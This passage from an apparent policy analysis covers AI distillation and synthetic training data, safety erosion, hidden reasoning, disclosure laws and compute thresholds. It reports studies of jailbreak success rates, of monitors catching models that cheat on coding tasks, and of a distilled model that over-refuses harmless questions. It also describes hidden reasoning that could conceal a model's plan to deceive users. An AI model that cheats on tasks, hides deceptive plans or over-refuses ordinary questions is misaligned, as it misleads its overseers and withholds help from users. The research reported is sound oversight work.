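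These results don't show that distillation caused the weakness, because nobody tested otherwise identical models trained without it. Open release is another possible cause. As UK AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor or ban its users, and anyone with the parameters can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The companies may also have put less effort into safety training.

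Controlled experiments come closer to isolating the effect of distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with small models that already refused harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using only harmless instructions. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

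| Student and test | Before distillation | Distilled in chat format | Distilled as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% |

The chat format adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Removing them partly protected the students, but the students also improved less at following instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, with no teacher, weakened Gemma about as much as distillation did, but weakened Llama less. So further training of any kind causes part of the damage.

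Teaching refusals directly can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that three open models became less safe after they were trained to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in many languages.

Other tests had mixed results. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a model distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information in 5% of attempts when instructed to protect it, compared with 22% for an ordinary model. But the distilled model refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%, and agreed with stereotypes more often. Distillation can weaken safeguards, but not uniformly, so regulators would have to test each distilled model separately.

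### Reasoning text that developers hide

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can help people detect misconduct. In a 2025 study, OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could read only the actions and final output.

A model's written reasoning is also excellent training data for a competitor. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one motive. Google replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries in 2025. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning, while DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed.

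Hiding the text makes outside research harder. Conmy did not trust the summaries and so avoided Gemini's Pro models in one experiment. An outsider who suspects that a model plans to deceive its user has to judge from a summary that another model may have written, and that summary could leave out the sentence that would reveal the plan.

Anthropic has also built software to detect customers who try to extract reasoning, and is developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation. An academic who sends thousands of similar prompts to study a model's reasoning could look much like a distiller. A copyright limit would worsen this conflict between blocking distillers and allowing research, because a rival's outputs become more valuable when human text is scarce. Developers could reduce the harm by giving vetted researchers and government testers the full text of the reasoning,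 which would reveal little to competitors.

### What generated data makes easier to control

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model more easily than remove it after training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The filtering didn't harm the models' other abilities, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner.

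Synthetic data gives a developer more chances to apply such a filter. A company that rephrases trillions of tokens already runs every page through a model, so it can check for dangerous material at the same time. But if the rephrasing model was trained on text about weapons, it could put back details that the filter removed. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it finds through a search engine, so filtering complements monitoring but can't replace it.

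Developers can also write data to encourage good behaviour. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages to add context and warnings, and generated examples of refusals and moral reasoning. They report that training a small model on this material from the start reduced the success rate of attacks on it from 38.8% to 8.4%. Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining reduced a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

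Safety learned during pretraining can pass to other models. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a model from the safety pretraining project as a teacher. The students wrote their own answers, and the teacher corrected them token by token. After this training, the students were harder to make unsafe through fine-tuning. Students from a different model family also benefited, but less. So although distillation can weaken safeguards, it can also spread them if the developer chooses a safe teacher and sets out to copy its safe behavior.

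Distillation can make unlearning, which is training a finished model to stop showing some ability, more durable. After unlearning, the ability usually stays in the model's parameters, and a little retraining brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues (2025) distilled such a model into a partly scrambled copy of itself. The copy learned what the original model still did, but much less of what it had suppressed. More scrambling made the unlearning more durable but required more computing power. In tests on simple language and arithmetic, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computing power.

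That result fits with subliminal learning, which is also weaker when student and teacher have less in common. A developer worried about hidden traits could train its students from scratch, though this is far more expensive than fine-tuning.

Outsiders benefit from all this only if they can verify it. A developer could use the same technique to make a model more honest or to make it favour the developer's products, and an outsider who can't see the training documents would struggle to tell which it had done. Tang and colleagues gave their teacher models a preference for an animal just by training them on invented documents that expressed it.

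### What developers have to disclose

The European Union asks for more information about synthetic data than California, but neither asks for enough to reconstruct how a developer made it.

The European Commission's 2025 template for training-data summaries has a section on synthetic data. A developer must disclose whether it generated training data, name the general-purpose models on the market that it used, and describe any unreleased ones in general terms. The section covers text that the developer generated or had others generate for it, but not chatbot answers that it happened to scrape from the web.

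The template doesn't require developers to give the synthetic share of their data. Developers report the total amount of text only in broad ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". A developer that replaced 10 trillion human-written tokens with synthetic ones could report the same range as before.

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether they bought or licensed any and whether the data includes copyrighted works. On synthetic data, they have to disclose only whether they used it, and nearly every frontier developer would answer yes. They may explain why they needed it, but they don't have to name the model that generated it. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets.

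The K2 Team voluntarily published a table of its teacher models, generation methods and token counts, which is far more than either law requires. A rule requiring the same table from every large developer would take little effort to follow. It would also let regulators see whether a copyright ruling had increased the use of synthetic data, which they can't tell from the summaries developers publish now.

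### Which computing power counts

Several AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of computing operations. Synthetic data and distillation make this threshold harder to apply because a developer can do much of the computing outside the final training run.

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes 10 trillion tokens, and the company trains a student with 30 billion parameters on those and 5 trillion others. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶:

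| What counts towards the student's total | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also generating its data | 1.27 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also training the teacher | 1.03 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

A recital in the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's total training compute, so this student would probably cross the European threshold. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention data generation. The student would therefore stay below California's threshold, even if it could do nearly everything its teacher could.

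If the rules always counted the teacher's training compute, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a tiny model on a thousand answers from a frontier model would have to count all the compute used to train the frontier model. Legislators could avoid this by counting a teacher's compute only when the teacher supplied a large share of the data, or by testing what the student can do. The European Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

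The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training the student above would cost less than $4 million, while generating its data would cost about $14 million. The clause might therefore have missed the student, depending on whether generating the data counted as a computing cost.

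New York later rewrote the Act to bring it closer to California's law. The version that takes effect in January 2027 puts its main duties on large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up or university that distills a frontier model will escape those duties, however capable the resulting model is. The Act still covers the largest developers, but it gives regulators little information about models that others have distilled from theirs.

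### The records that licences and lawsuits leave

Copyright disputes have given outsiders some of their best information about training data. Lawyers in *Bartz* uncovered Anthropic's pirate libraries and its book-scanning programme. In the New York litigation, OpenAI had to let the plaintiffs' lawyers search its training data on secure computers. A court can compel a developer to produce emails and datasets that no transparency law covers, and can punish it for destroying them.

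But this kind of disclosure is erratic. It begins only when somebody sues and covers only what the claims concern, and much of it stays sealed. A settlement usually ends it. The searches can also go wrong. In November 2024 the New York Times told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the work done by the newspaper's lawyers.

Licences create records without a lawsuit. A contract identifies what the developer received, when, and for what purpose, and the publisher keeps its own copy. If a collecting society handled the payments, a regulator could consult one set of accounts for thousands of publishers. However, the contracts are usually confidential, and they don't show how much of the licensed material the developer used to train a particular model.

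When a developer generates its own training text, no seller holds a copy of a contract, and an author who can't find her sentences in that text has less reason to sue, and so to obtain the developer's files. Outsiders would probably learn more about training if a copyright limit moved it from scraped pages to licensed archives, but they would learn less if the limit moved it to privately generated text, unless the law also made developers keep the prompts, the seed text and the name of the model that wrote each batch. Mukherjee and Chang's proposed presumption would indirectly encourage such record-keeping, because a developer would need those records to prove that its data was clean.
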